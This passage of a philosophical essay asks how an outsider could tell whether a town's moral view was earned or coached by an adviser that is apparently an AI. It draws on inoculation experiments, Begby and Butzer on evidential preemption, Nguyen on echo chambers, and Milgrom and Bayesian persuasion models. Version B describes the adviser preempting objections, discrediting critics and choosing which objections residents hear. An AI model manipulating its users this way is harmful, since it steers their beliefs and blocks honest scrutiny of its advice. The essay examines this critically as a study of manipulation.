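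In other experiments, Maertens and colleagues showed people a short video about emotionally manipulative language, then tested whether they could tell manipulative social media posts from neutral ones. This prepares people better than giving them a stock of replies, because someone who can recognize manipulation can still listen to a good argument. If an experiment measures only whether people kept their opinion, we can't use it to distinguish these two kinds of preparation.

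### New objections

If the 1961 result held generally, an outsider could expose coaching simply by raising an objection that the adviser had never mentioned. Residents who had only learned replies would do no better against it than people who had not been coached.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010), which pooled the results of many experiments, found no significant difference between people's resistance to objections that the inoculation had refuted and their resistance to new ones.

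One explanation for the conflict, proposed by McGuire himself, is timing. Two earlier experiments, one by McGuire alone and one with Demetrios Papageorgis, had left two days or a week between defence and attack, and had found good protection against new objections. In 1961 the attack followed immediately. McGuire suggested that refutations make people look for further support for their belief, which takes time when they have never had to defend it. Giving them supporting arguments spares them the search, which would explain why the combined preparation worked so much better against new objections.

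Maertens and colleagues doubt that protection grows after a delay, because in their experiments it faded, most quickly at the start. Their evidence isn't decisive against McGuire. In the climate experiment, they measured people on the first day and about eight days later, so they could have missed a gain that lasted only a few days. They also studied misinformation on subjects that people had probably heard debated before.

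That difference between topics may be another part of the explanation. McGuire warned that his findings might not apply to controversial beliefs, because people who hold them already know that others disagree and so have more reason to collect supporting arguments. Later researchers have often studied politics, health policy and other disputed topics. Fransen and colleagues also point out that the meta-analysis left out McGuire's experiments because he had not reported enough statistics. Its finding is therefore mostly about beliefs and treatments other than those he tested.

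Experiments can also differ in how closely a new objection resembles the earlier one. Two arguments against yearly check-ups have more in common than an argument about school places and one about inheritance. *Fighting fire with fire* (2025) cites evidence that persuading people to doubt one conspiracy theory does not always make them doubt others. Maertens and colleagues cite a more recent meta-analysis in which inoculation against particular claims worked better than inoculation against general techniques of manipulation, perhaps because particular claims are easier to recognise when people meet them again.

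An unfamiliar objection is probably a better test than a familiar one, but it won't reliably expose coaching. A resident who answers every familiar objection but fails against an unfamiliar one may well have been repeating replies. One who withstands the unfamiliar objection may have learned something, or may have had the combined preparation and enough time to build on it. Residents in version B have had ten years, and by now it may be hard to find an objection the adviser has not already covered.

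A challenger could also vary the form of the attack. Compton and van der Linden describe an experiment on compulsory final exams at college, in which researchers warned people to expect sarcasm. The warning removed sarcasm's persuasive advantage, but when warned people met an argument without sarcasm, they resisted it less than they would have without the warning. If the adviser has taught residents to expect slick speakers from the city, they might be less prepared for a quiet father who shows them his notebook recording twenty years of savings.

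He would first have to get a hearing. In an experiment by Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, people whom the researchers had warned about dubious experts chose fewer headlines from those experts, although the inoculation failed to neutralise the misinformation itself. A warning can thus protect a view by reducing the number of challenges it meets. (It may sometimes be rational to discount a speaker after such a warning, depending on who gave it and why.)

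### The size of the effect

Banas and Rains combined 41 comparisons of inoculation with no treatment, involving 10,660 people. The average effect was d = 0.43, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Inoculation's advantage over messages that gave only supporting arguments was about half as large, at d = 0.22.

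These figures can replace one of the guesses in the earlier calculation. Suppose that, without coaching, half the people with an unearned view would give it up when challenged. If resistance follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.43 standard deviations means that about 67% would keep it. If 90% of earned views survive each challenge, as assumed earlier, surviving five independent challenges would then raise the probability that a view was earned from 50% to about 82%, compared with 95% without coaching.

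An ordinary inoculation therefore weakens the test without ruining it. An inoculation would need an effect of about d = 1.2, nearly three times the average, to raise the survival of unearned views to 0.88, as in the earlier example of coaching. But the average comes mostly from people who read or watched something once, for a few minutes, and nobody has measured the effect of ten years of inoculation.

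Fransen and colleagues repeated the first inoculation experiment, which McGuire and Papageorgis published in 1961. In the new study, 679 students at three Dutch universities read essays on two beliefs, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that it is important to invest in education. Two to seven days later, they read a strong attack on each belief. Belief fell by 2.22 points on a 15-point scale among students who had received no preparation, by 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments, and by 1.40 among those who had read refutations of opposing arguments. The difference between refutations and no preparation was roughly d = 0.42, almost exactly the average in the meta-analysis.

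Inoculation reduced the loss of belief from 3.04 to 1.74 points for education, but only from 1.40 to 1.06 for antibiotics, a difference that could be due to chance. Fransen and colleagues note that the antibiotics essays were the original ones, more than sixty years old, and might no longer have been convincing.

The way the researchers selected students was also a weakness. They did not measure belief until after the students had read the defence, and they did not invite anyone who scored below 10 to the second session. Since the essays had slightly changed students' beliefs, this rule may have removed different kinds of students from each group. The groups ended up similar in size, so any resulting bias is unlikely to explain the whole result.

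A pilot study for the replication found that none of the original beliefs was still beyond question. Among 56 students, average agreement with them ranged from 6.25 to 11.73, below the 13 that the researchers required. A belief that one generation takes for granted can be disputed by the next. The reverse could also happen, and after ten years children in the town may take the rule about school places for granted, much as McGuire's students did with brushing their teeth.

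Research on conspiracy theories has found even smaller effects. A meta-analysis by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz, covered in PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, found an average effect of 0.16 for attempts to reduce these beliefs, with large differences between studies. The meta-analysis included methods besides inoculation, and talking someone out of a belief is probably harder than helping them keep one, so the figure doesn't show that coaching in the town would have little effect.

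### Fading and reminders

Banas and Rains found signs that protection weakens after about two weeks. Maertens and colleagues studied this in five experiments with 11,759 people, and gave some of them a second treatment, or booster, after about ten days.

The climate message had an effect of d = 0.74 on the first day, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. Among people who read it a second time, the effect at 29 days was 0.48, though the difference between one reading and two could be due to chance. *Bad News*, an online game in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading some themselves, had an initial effect of 0.78, but after nine days the effect was 0.24 and no longer statistically significant.

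The last experiment used the video about emotional language and compared three kinds of booster. After 29 days, people who had seen the video once retained about 78% of the original effect. Those who saw it again retained about 86%, and so did those who saw a new video that only repeated the warning about misinformation. People who saw a video that repeated the lesson without the warning retained the full effect. Across the five experiments, how much people remembered predicted their resistance better than how motivated they were to resist did.

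If protection depends mainly on memory, a long gap between the teaching and the challenge should make the survival test more informative. Someone who has memorised replies will forget them, while someone who understands why the view is right may be able to work out a reply again. Socrates made a similar point about true opinions. But people also forget good reasons, so a failure after a gap does not prove coaching. It would be better to compare residents' answers soon after a lesson with their answers a year later, to see whether they had lost only the wording or the point as well.

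In the town, it is hard to arrange a gap in the coaching, because the adviser can repeat the lesson in any conversation with residents. Compton and van der Linden also report that inoculated people talk more about the subject afterwards, which may spread the protection to people who never received the treatment. If an outsider asked the adviser to stop coaching for a year, the residents might continue coaching each other.

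### Warning people about inoculation

Since a warning can protect people against persuasion, it might also protect them against inoculation. Banas and Miller (2013) tested such a warning, which they called metainoculation, in *Inducing Resistance to Conspiracy Theory Propaganda*. Their 312 participants watched a 40-minute chapter of *Loose Change*, a film claiming that the American government was involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Inoculated participants resisted the film better than the others, especially if the inoculation dealt with specific facts. The inoculation worked less well when Banas and Miller also warned people about it.

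This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to undo coaching. In the town, a critic could tell residents that the adviser had rehearsed them, and that their ready answers might come more from the rehearsals than from the strength of their case. Unlike in the disclosure test, the aim would be to make residents less resistant before the next visitor speaks.

However, metainoculation does not separate good views from bad ones any better than inoculation does. Banas and Miller's warning made people less resistant to a film whose claims were wrong. In version A, a critic who gave the same warning might lead residents to distrust an adviser that had taught them honestly and to give up a view they had earned.

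The warning improves the survival test only if it weakens unearned views more than earned ones. Suppose that coaching has raised the survival of unearned views to 67%, as in the estimate above, and that a warning lowers it to 55%. Without the warning, five survivals raise a 50% probability that a view was earned to 82%. If the warning also lowers the survival of earned views from 90% to 80%, five survivals raise the probability to about 87%. If it lowers the survival of earned views to 70%, they raise it only to about 77%. Banas and Miller's experiment doesn't show which is more likely, because they did not separate people who understood the evidence about the attacks from people who had never doubted the official account.

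The warning would also reach residents only after ten years of messages, whereas a participant in an experiment has just one short message to reconsider. The adviser could respond by predicting the warning, telling residents that outsiders who run out of arguments will call them brainwashed. That would inoculate residents against metainoculation, and the two sides could go on countering each other with no obvious stopping point.

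A more specific warning is likely to do less harm to earned views. The critic could show residents the adviser's version of an objection beside the version its supporters give, rather than telling residents to distrust their preparation. Residents in version A would find little difference between the two. Those in version B might see that they had practised against a much weaker objection. That would give them a reason to reconsider, and they could check that reason for themselves.

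## When a warning makes it rational to discount an objection

Experiments on inoculation show that a warning can make people harder to persuade, but they don't show whether those people are being unreasonable. Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "The leaflet will say not to take these with aspirin, but at your dose it's fine." If the patient ignores that advice in the leaflet, most people would think her sensible. Now suppose a man leaving a party tells his passengers, "My wife will tell you I'm too drunk to drive, but I'm all right." He has given them the same kind of warning, but they shouldn't discount his wife's objection.

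### Begby on evidential preemption

The philosopher Endre Begby named this kind of warning in *Evidential Preemption* (2021). In evidential preemption, a speaker asserts something and also warns listeners that they will later meet evidence against it. The speaker implies that this evidence is misleading or that the assertion already allows for it.

*Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer 2024) quotes Begby's formula, "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p", and one of Begby's examples. In 2015 the American television host Bill O'Reilly told his audience that wages had fallen under President Obama. He said Obama would blame the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were machines replacing people and the high cost of doing business. O'Reilly did not have to show that the recession was harmless. The technique suits a speaker who knows the audience will hear opponents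 later, when the speaker isn't there to answer them.

Begby distinguishes attacking the people who will present the evidence from claiming to have taken the evidence into account already. His argument that the second kind can work on a reasonable person goes like this, applied to the town:

1. A resident may reasonably believe the adviser when it says that buying school places is wrong.
2. Whatever entitles her to believe this also entitles her to trust the adviser's judgement of the evidence on the question.
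3. The warning is part of that judgement. It tells her that visitors will say the rule punishes thrift, and that this does not change the conclusion.
4. So she may accept the warning as well.
5. When a visitor says that the rule punishes thrift, she has already taken this into account.
6. So she need not become less confident.

Much of the argument depends on step 2, which is plausible. If she thought the adviser had looked at only half the evidence, she would have little reason to believe its conclusion either.

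Begby also argues from probabilities, and an invented example shows how. A resident is 90% confident in a view (odds of 9 to 1), and a retired head teacher is coming to speak in her town. The resident doesn't know what the head teacher thinks, but estimates that the head teacher would oppose the view with probability 0.4 if it is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. Without a warning, hearing the head teacher oppose it multiplies the resident's odds by 0.4/0.8, which reduces them to 4.5 to 1, or about 82% confidence.

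Now suppose the adviser told the resident the day before what the head teacher would say, and the resident was sure that it was correct. She then expects the head teacher to oppose the view whether it is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1/1 and the speech leaves her odds where they were. Someone who has read the score learns nothing about who won from watching a recording of the match. (This counts only the fact that the head teacher disagrees. Her speech might also contain an argument that nobody predicted.)

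If Begby is right, people may be reasoning well even when a teacher has badly misled them. According to McKenna's review of Begby's book *Prejudice*, Begby uses preemption to argue that even prejudiced beliefs can be justified. One of his examples is Jonny, who sees mostly boys in his maths class and hears from his teachers that boys are better at maths. If the teachers add that people will deny this out of politeness, Jonny may be entitled to discount the denials.

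### Butzer's objection

Butzer disputes the inference to step 4. Begby assumes that the resident's trust in the adviser stays fixed when it gives the warning. But the warning is evidence that other people disagree, so it should make her trust the adviser a little less. Someone who asks a stranger the time can believe him if he says "two o'clock", but she should wonder whether he is reliable if he says, "Other people may tell you it's four, but I say it's two."

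Begby answers that nobody has a motive to mislead people about the time, whereas it is easy to imagine one in politics and ethics. So Butzer turns to the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its earlier ruling on abortion. A random passer-by gains no authority by correctly predicting what the other side will say. A professor of constitutional law already has authority, so a listener who has heard her may reasonably ignore a television pundit. But the listener cannot reasonably ignore an equally eminent professor who disagrees, even if the first professor predicted the disagreement.

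By Butzer's argument, the resident in the head teacher example would drop from 90% to 82% on the day of the warning. The speech would then change nothing, as Begby says, but only because the resident had already adjusted.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly raised a related problem, which Butzer discusses. Two experts, Smith and Jones, would each warn a listener against the other, and a coin toss determines which of them she meets first. If the first expert's warning made it rational to discount the second expert, her beliefs would depend on the coin toss. Begby agrees that the warnings don't justify this here, but thinks Smith's warning would if she had good grounds to trust Smith and knew nothing about Jones. Butzer replies that she should still become slightly less confident when Smith tells her that Jones disagrees.

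Butzer's objection succeeds against Begby's general argument, because a learner can't accept a warning and ignore the disagreement it reveals. But a warning can do more than change when she takes the disagreement into account. Without one, the doctor's patient would have read the leaflet at home and wondered whether the doctor had forgotten about the aspirin. She can learn from the warning, but not from the leaflet, that he hadn't forgotten.

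The same can be true of the adviser. Suppose that, after considering the head teacher's opinion, it would stand by its conclusion with probability 0.9 if that conclusion is right and 0.45 if it is wrong. Learning that it does stand by its conclusion doubles the resident's odds, raising her confidence from 82% back to 90%. If the adviser would have dismissed the head teacher's opinion whatever it was, the two probabilities are equal and the resident should stay at 82%. In version A, residents have some reason to take the adviser's warnings seriously, because they have seen it give up parts of its proposal when critics had a point. Residents in version B have no such reason.

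Residents will also find it harder to judge an adviser on morality than a doctor, because they can see whether a doctor's patients recover. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, suggests that morality may be a "cognitive island", a subject on which no empirical check can show whether a supposed expert is one. The residents' trust may rest largely on ten years of sound advice about household budgets, which is good evidence of financial skill but not of moral expertise.

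Even when a learner is right to discount an objection, the fact that she kept her view is weak evidence that she earned the update. If she kept it because she trusted the adviser's warning, she would probably have done so whether or not she had earned the update, so the likelihood ratio for that challenge is close to 1. An outsider would learn more from the adviser's track record.

### Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles

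Preemption can also protect the beliefs of a whole community. Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of closed community that people often confuse. An epistemic bubble is a social network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Someone who gets all her news from professors of aesthetics, for example, may hear about every new opera but not that her country is sliding into fascism. An echo chamber is a community whose members trust one another much more than outsiders, because their shared beliefs include reasons to distrust outsiders. They may hear the other side often and still distrust it.

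Exposure to objections repairs a bubble because nobody has taught its members to distrust the people they haven't heard from. If the residents have never met a couple who saved for twenty years to help their daughter, meeting one would supply what they lacked. (Keeping such couples away is a different way for a teacher to protect a view.) In an echo chamber, the residents would already have an explanation for the couple, perhaps that people who benefit from unfairness always call it thrift, so hearing from them would only provide another example.

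Nguyen, drawing on Begby's early work, points out that when critics say exactly what a leader predicted, followers have some reason to trust the leader more, which might even strengthen their view. That reason is often very weak. If a drunk man correctly predicts that his wife will say he is too drunk to drive, this shows only that he knows his wife. A correct prediction supports a view only when it was more likely to come true if the view was right than if it was wrong, and critics are, if anything, more likely to attack a wrong view.

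Nguyen's claim that mere exposure has no effect on people in an echo chamber is probably too strong. In Guess and Coppock's experiments, people shifted their views a little towards evidence they disliked, although nobody had first taught them to distrust the researchers. Nguyen is more convincing about studies which find that liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites. These studies are evidence against bubbles, but echo chambers could exist even if everyone read every source.

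Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, likewise thinks that people at the political extremes usually know the other side's standard arguments. He adds that retreating into an echo chamber can be rational, because people depend on others for information, and when many speakers are trying to mislead them, it makes sense to trust those who have agreed with them on important questions. But Begby assumes that people start with justified beliefs. If the adviser's coaching produced a resident's first beliefs about fairness, a resident who uses those beliefs to choose whom to trust will spread any mistake in them.

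*What's so bad about echo chambers?* (2023) describes how Guinevere Turner reasoned well from a bad start. She grew up in an isolated commune whose leader said that a UFO would take its members to Venus on 5 January 1974. She believed him, which was hardly irrational, since everyone she trusted believed him too and she had no evidence against him. But her belief was unearned, because she would presumably have believed him just as readily if he had said Mars. Similarly, a resident of version B may be reasonable to discount the visitors and still hold a view she did not earn.

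Nguyen thinks the way out of an echo chamber begins with trusting an outsider. Derek Black, the child of a neo-Nazi, was a star of white nationalist talk radio as a teenager. At college almost everyone shunned Black, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting Black to his Shabbat dinners. Black slowly came to trust him, left the movement and spent years building a new worldview. This suggests that a stranger who speaks in the town hall for an afternoon may be a poor challenger, however good the objection, and that a resident might learn more from hearing it from her brother.

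### Teaching an objection and disarming it

Good teachers also tell learners what opponents will say. A history teacher might explain what Holocaust deniers claim and why it is false, partly so that deniers won't fool the pupils later. Begby accepts that preemption can guide people with limited abilities through complicated evidence. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey even doubts that such people need to hear the other side. She argues that someone who learns about climate change from a reputable scientist gains nothing by also consulting a denier, and risks acquiring false beliefs.

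*What's so bad about echo chambers?* replies that this person would miss the chance to acquire "criticism-answering reasons", which explain what is wrong with an objection. These reasons help a true belief last, because the person can defend it when other people no longer protect it. On this account, a group that examines objections carefully and passes the replies on to its members is not an echo chamber, so supplying replies can't be what was wrong with the coaching in version B.

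Giving reasons does not reliably distinguish teaching from merely disarming an objection. A parent who tells a five-year-old, "A stranger may say I sent him, but don't go with him," need not explain why, and McGuire's inoculations contained plenty of reasons, although he had written them as propaganda. Reasons do help, because a learner can check them later, as the child will be able to when she is older. But a learner who has only rehearsed a reply may never have checked the reason it contains, even if that reason is good.

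Stating the objection at full strength is a better sign of teaching. A resident who has heard the savers' case as the savers would put it can judge whether the adviser's reply answers it. But this sign is not conclusive, because a teacher of twelve-year-olds has to simplify, and a dishonest teacher can state an objection perfectly and then add that only greedy people find it convincing.

Attacking the speaker in this way protects a view from many more objections than answering the argument does. A reply to the objection about thrift deals with that objection and perhaps a few like it, but residents who believe the savers are greedy can dismiss anything the savers say, including objections the adviser has never thought of.

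Some speakers deserve such distrust. A tobacco company pays its scientists, which is a reason to doubt what they say about lung cancer whether or not smoking causes it. Nguyen admits to distrusting, on every social or moral topic, anyone who favours therapy to change people's sexual orientation. That may be sensible on other topics, but it can't help settle whether the therapy is wrong. Likewise, if the only evidence that the savers are greedy is that they defend helping their daughter, the residents must assume their own view is right in order to dismiss the people who deny it.

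The most important difference is probably whether the learner could still change her mind if an objection turned out to be good. If she couldn't, the teaching would have worked whatever the reasons were. She doesn't have to take every objection seriously. The history teacher's pupils, for example, can ignore the deniers' usual claims and still respond to real evidence.

An outsider can test whether an adviser has taught residents well or only taught them to dismiss objections, without settling the moral question, by raising factual objections. Suppose the adviser has told residents that 300 children a year lose a school place to a richer family, but the council's records show 30. A visitor could bring the records. Residents who were taught well should want to know which figure is right, and might become less sure of their view. Those who were taught to dismiss objections may say that visitors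 always quibble about numbers. The visitor should also make a claim that the records contradict, and afterwards tell residents that it was false, because someone who accepts both claims may only be agreeable.

Residents can also look at the adviser's past warnings. A good teacher will sometimes say, "They'll tell you this, and they have a point." If the adviser has warned residents about forty objections in ten years without conceding that any had merit, it may have been right every time. But if it would have dismissed a good objection too, its warning gives residents no reason to discount the forty-first.

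## Control over which objections a learner meets

An adviser doesn't need to disarm an objection that residents never hear. Suppose there are ten serious objections to the town's view about parents, and the view has a fault that three of them expose. Residents can answer the other seven, but anyone who heard one of the three and thought it through would give up the view. If visitors bring five of the ten objections, drawn at random, only 21 of the 252 possible sets leave out all three, so the faulty view would survive about 8% of the time. A sound view, with an answer to all ten, would always survive. Survival is therefore twelve times as likely if the view is sound, so it would raise a 50% probability that the view is sound to about 92%.

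Now suppose the adviser chooses the five objections from the seven that residents can answer. A faulty view then survives every time, just as a sound one does, so the probability stays at 50%. The residents have answered five real objections from five sincere critics, and the adviser has said nothing false.

The choice of visitors makes the evidence unreliable both on whether the view is sound and on whether the residents earned it, which are separate questions. Residents who would have changed their minds on hearing any of the three objections will keep the view if they never hear them, whatever the reasons for it are.

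Asking for more objections helps less when the adviser chooses them. If seven were drawn at random, a faulty view would survive only once in 120 times, but the adviser could choose seven easy ones. An eighth would have to be a hard one. However, an outsider would not know to insist on eight without knowing that there were ten objections and that residents could answer only seven of them.

### Ways of choosing

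The simplest way to control which objections a learner meets is to leave some out. The adviser draws up the list of speakers and leaves off the couple who saved for twenty years.

Whoever controls which objections a learner meets can also allow an objection but choose a poor version of it. If the only visitor to defend thrift is a man who thinks poor families deserve what they get, residents will remember the man and may feel they have answered the case for thrift.

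The order and timing of objections also matter. A hard objection may have little effect in the first week, before residents know enough to see its point, and when it comes up again they can say they have already discussed it. The same objection may have little effect in the tenth year, when many of them have turned down school places for their own children and would find it painful to learn that they needn't have. Starting with easy objections also helps the adviser, because people who believe they have resisted a strong attack become more certain of their opinion.

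Finally, the adviser can flood the town with easy objections. If it adds ten easy ones to the original ten, five drawn at random from the twenty will miss all three hard ones about 40% of the time. If it adds thirty instead, five drawn from the forty will miss all three about 66% of the time.

The table compares some of these cases, assuming that a sound view always survives.

| How the five objections were chosen | Faulty view survives | Ratio | Probability of "sound" |
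|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all ten | 8% | 12 | 92% |
| Probably at random, but with one chance in ten that the adviser chose them | 17.5% | 5.7 | 85% |
| At random, after the adviser removed two of the three hard ones | 37.5% | 2.7 | 73% |
| At random, after the adviser added ten easy ones | 40% | 2.5 | 71% |
| By the adviser | 100% | 1 | 50% |

A draw of objections can be random even if the adviser has already removed hard ones from the list or added easy ones. If the moral update survived the objections drawn, someone who had confirmed that nobody tampered with the draw would greatly overestimate how strong the evidence was that the update had been earned.

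### Reading silence as bad news

Economists have asked how much a listener can learn from someone who can withhold information but can't lie. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and earns more the more he sells. He can conceal any of the data but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration.

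Milgrom proved that if a buyer always acts in her own interest on whatever she hears, the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant to her decision, including the unfavorable data, because she treats silence as bad news. Suppose every used car has a certificate grading it from 1 to 10. The seller of a 10 will show the certificate. A buyer who isn't shown one can then conclude that the grade is 9 at most, so the seller of a 9 will show his too, to avoid his car being taken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to an 8, a 7 and so on down, until only the seller of a 1 has nothing to gain from showing the certificate.

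A resident could try the same thing. If the adviser never mentions what savers think of the rule, she could assume that savers have a very good case. But the result depends on conditions that mostly fail for moral objections:

- The buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. In effect, as Milgrom points out, she can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Every car has one certificate, but nobody has a complete list of the objections to a moral view.
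- The buyer knows what the salesman wants. Residents who think the adviser wants only what is best for them have no reason to be suspicious of its silence.
- The buyer can see how good or bad a piece of data is. A grade is a number, whereas judging an objection takes moral judgement, which the adviser has been shaping for ten years.
- Telling and listening cost nothing. Residents have jobs, and can't spend every evening at the town hall.

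Milgrom also studied what happens when the last condition fails. If the salesman has N pieces of data and the buyer can take in only k of them, there is an equilibrium in which he shows her the k most favourable. She isn't fooled, because she assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one she has seen. A resident who has heard five objections could likewise assume that every objection she hasn't heard is at least as hard as the hardest of the five. This sensible rule would stop her from concluding that the rest are easy because she answered those five easily, but it wouldn't tell her how much harder the others are or whether she could answer them.

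Silence is also less informative when the speaker may have nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests of his product are sometimes inconclusive. If he finds that the quality is low, he says nothing, and buyers can't tell him from a seller whose tests were inconclusive. Suppose that half of all products are good and that six tests in ten are inconclusive. If sellers speak up only when they know the product is good, a silent seller's product still has a 37.5% chance of being good, so a seller who knows his product is bad gains by staying silent. In this kind of setting, the seller always withholds some information. Similarly, an adviser that has found an unanswerable objection can stay silent and be mistaken for one that looked and found none.

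### Rival informants

Several informed parties with different interests may tell residents what a single party would leave out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a listener who is sophisticated and well informed, including about what the speakers want, may not need competition. For a listener who is neither, competition is generally not enough. It helps most when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, and can then reduce or even remove the listener's need for prior knowledge and suspicion.

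According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, full disclosure in such models requires that somebody wants the truth known, whatever it turns out to be. The savers meet this condition for the objection about thrift, but there may be nobody who wants other objections known. For example, an estate agent may have noticed that rich parents who can no longer buy school places now buy houses beside the best school. This is an excellent objection to the rule, but the agent earns commission on those houses and so has a reason not to raise it.

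Adding critics can make matters worse. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found that when speakers must give something up to disclose information, they may disclose less because others are disclosing, and having more speakers can leave the listener worse off. For example, a critic who would have to take a day off work to visit the town may reasonably assume that another critic will go.

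### Designing the investigation

Even if the adviser had to report everything that happened during visits, it could still decide in advance what kind of visits to arrange. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show how much this choice can help with the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result of his investigation, but he decides whom to question and which forensic tests to order.

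The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30 of every 100 defendants if an investigation always revealed the truth. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people. The judge works out that each of these 60 has a 50% chance of being guilty, and convicts them all.

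The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and she reasons correctly, but the evidence doesn't make her verdicts more accurate overall. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, convicting all 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 of the 70 innocent ones. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

An adviser could likewise choose a programme of visits that every sound view and many faulty ones would survive, then publish a full and honest account of every visit. An outsider who knew how the adviser had chosen the programme could calculate how strongly survival indicates that a view is sound, as the judge does. An outsider who read only the account, and assumed the visits were a fair test, would do worse than the judge.

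The prosecutor has to report whatever he finds. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, show that a persuader can often do just as well without that obligation, even when the listener doesn't know how many tests there were. In one of their examples, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer will take it only if she is at least 75% sure it is good. The seller can run a random number of tests in private and choose which results to show.

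If the seller can run two tests on average, she chooses a test that a good product always passes and a bad one passes a fifth of the time. She repeats it as often as she can and shows the buyer a single pass if she gets one. If the buyer knew that only one test had been run, a pass would make her 83% sure the product was good. She allows for the chance that the seller ran several tests and picked the best result, which lowers her confidence to exactly 75%, and she buys. Her suspicion was correct, but the seller had allowed for it by choosing a more demanding test. The result requires that the seller can always run at least one test and that the buyer has some response the seller would like no better than the outcomes the seller is aiming for.

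In the town, the private tests might be rehearsals in which the adviser tries an objection on a few residents at home, then brings it to the town hall only if they cope with it. The audience would see the residents do well that evening but could not know how many rehearsals had gone badly.

### The tobacco strategy

Real propagandists have selected evidence on a large scale. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, recount how the heads of six American tobacco companies met in December 1953, after alarming findings about cigarettes and cancer, and agreed to use science to counter them. In 1954 their new research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research. Much of the research the companies promoted was genuine and came from scientists with no connection to the industry.

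Weatherall and colleagues used simulations to test whether selectively shared evidence could mislead reasonable people. In their model, a group of scientists compares an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policy makers start out doubtful about the new treatment and revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem as results come in from the scientists they listen to. A propagandist also sends them real results, but only those in which the new treatment happened to do badly. In many of the simulations, the scientists became sure that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse.

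The propagandist depends on studies that come out wrong by chance, which happens more often when studies are small. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, it will fail more often than it succeeds in about 26% of studies with ten patients, but in fewer than one in a thousand studies with a thousand patients. A propagandist that runs its own studies therefore does best to make them as small as possible. In the extreme case, it could treat a thousand patients, call each one a separate study, and publish only the failures.

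An adviser can break up moral objections in a similar way, even though the objections aren't random samples. The couple who saved for twenty years might say that they went without holidays, that they did it out of love, and that their daughter planned her life around their promise. If residents hear the first point in March, the second in June and the third in October, they may find a fair answer to each without ever facing all three together, as the couple would present them.

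The simulation also suggests that a larger public debate can make selection easier. When policy makers listened to a fixed number of scientists, adding more scientists often left the policy makers worse off, because the propagandist then had more misleading results to choose from. Similarly, a moral question that thousands of people argue about will produce many sincere opponents with weak arguments, and an adviser can choose to invite them.

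These policy makers are more trusting than Milgrom's buyer. They treat the propagandist's results like anyone else's and never ask what the propagandist left out. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that people might do better if they allowed for selective reporting, though they note that some reasonable-looking rules for handling unreliable sources lead to lasting polarisation. In the simulations, listening to more scientists directly protected policy makers more reliably, which for a resident would mean finding critics without the adviser's help.

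### Evidence one does not possess

Even a resident who doesn't suspect the adviser knows there are objections she hasn't heard. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls this the problem of unpossessed evidence and discusses it in a 2015 article and in his book *Knowing Our Limits* (2019). In one of his examples, a woman studied free will years ago and formed a view after reading a dozen articles and a couple of books. In a library, she notices dozens of books on the subject that she has never opened, some of which argue against her view.

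Ballantyne offers several arguments that this should trouble her. One is that she has very probably missed something that would undermine her belief, and that this is a reason to give the belief up unless she can answer that reason. Another is that she has no good reason to think that what she has read is a fair sample of the evidence. A sample is fair, in Ballantyne's sense, if every other set of the same size was equally likely to be chosen. Five objections drawn at random from ten are a fair sample, unlike five that the adviser chose or the books that a student happens to pick up.

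If these arguments worked as stated, they would leave people with very few justified beliefs. Most people have read almost none of the research on smoking and lung disease, but they are still right to believe that smoking causes it. A large amount of unread evidence is alarming only if there is some reason to expect it to contradict the belief.

Even a fair sample, in Ballantyne's sense, may serve a learner less well than the strongest objections from each side. Someone with time for twelve articles on free will would do better to ask specialists on each side for their best six than to read twelve at random, most of which would be mediocre. A single decisive objection can also outweigh a hundred weak ones, so a sample with the right proportion of each may still mislead. In the ten-objection example, if someone could identify the three hard objections, a resident who heard only those would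 learn more than one who heard five at random.

A resident should be troubled to learn that competent people have looked at evidence she lacks and think it counts against her. If she discovers that the adviser turned away a respected philosopher who has written a book against the town's rule, she can't dismiss the book by reasoning that the rule is right and so the book must be mistaken. That would treat the philosopher like someone who thinks the earth is flat. She should be less confident in the rule until she, or someone she has independent reason to trust, has read the book.

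Goldberg, in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, doubts that evidence people don't have can make their beliefs unjustified. He argues that Gilbert Harman, whose examples inspired the idea, meant them to show only that such evidence can deprive people of knowledge. This seems fair to a resident who doesn't know that the adviser turned anyone away, since she reasoned well from the evidence she had and can't be blamed for her view. An outsider who does know should still give little weight to the fact that her view survived the objections she met.

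### Slavery and the control of argument

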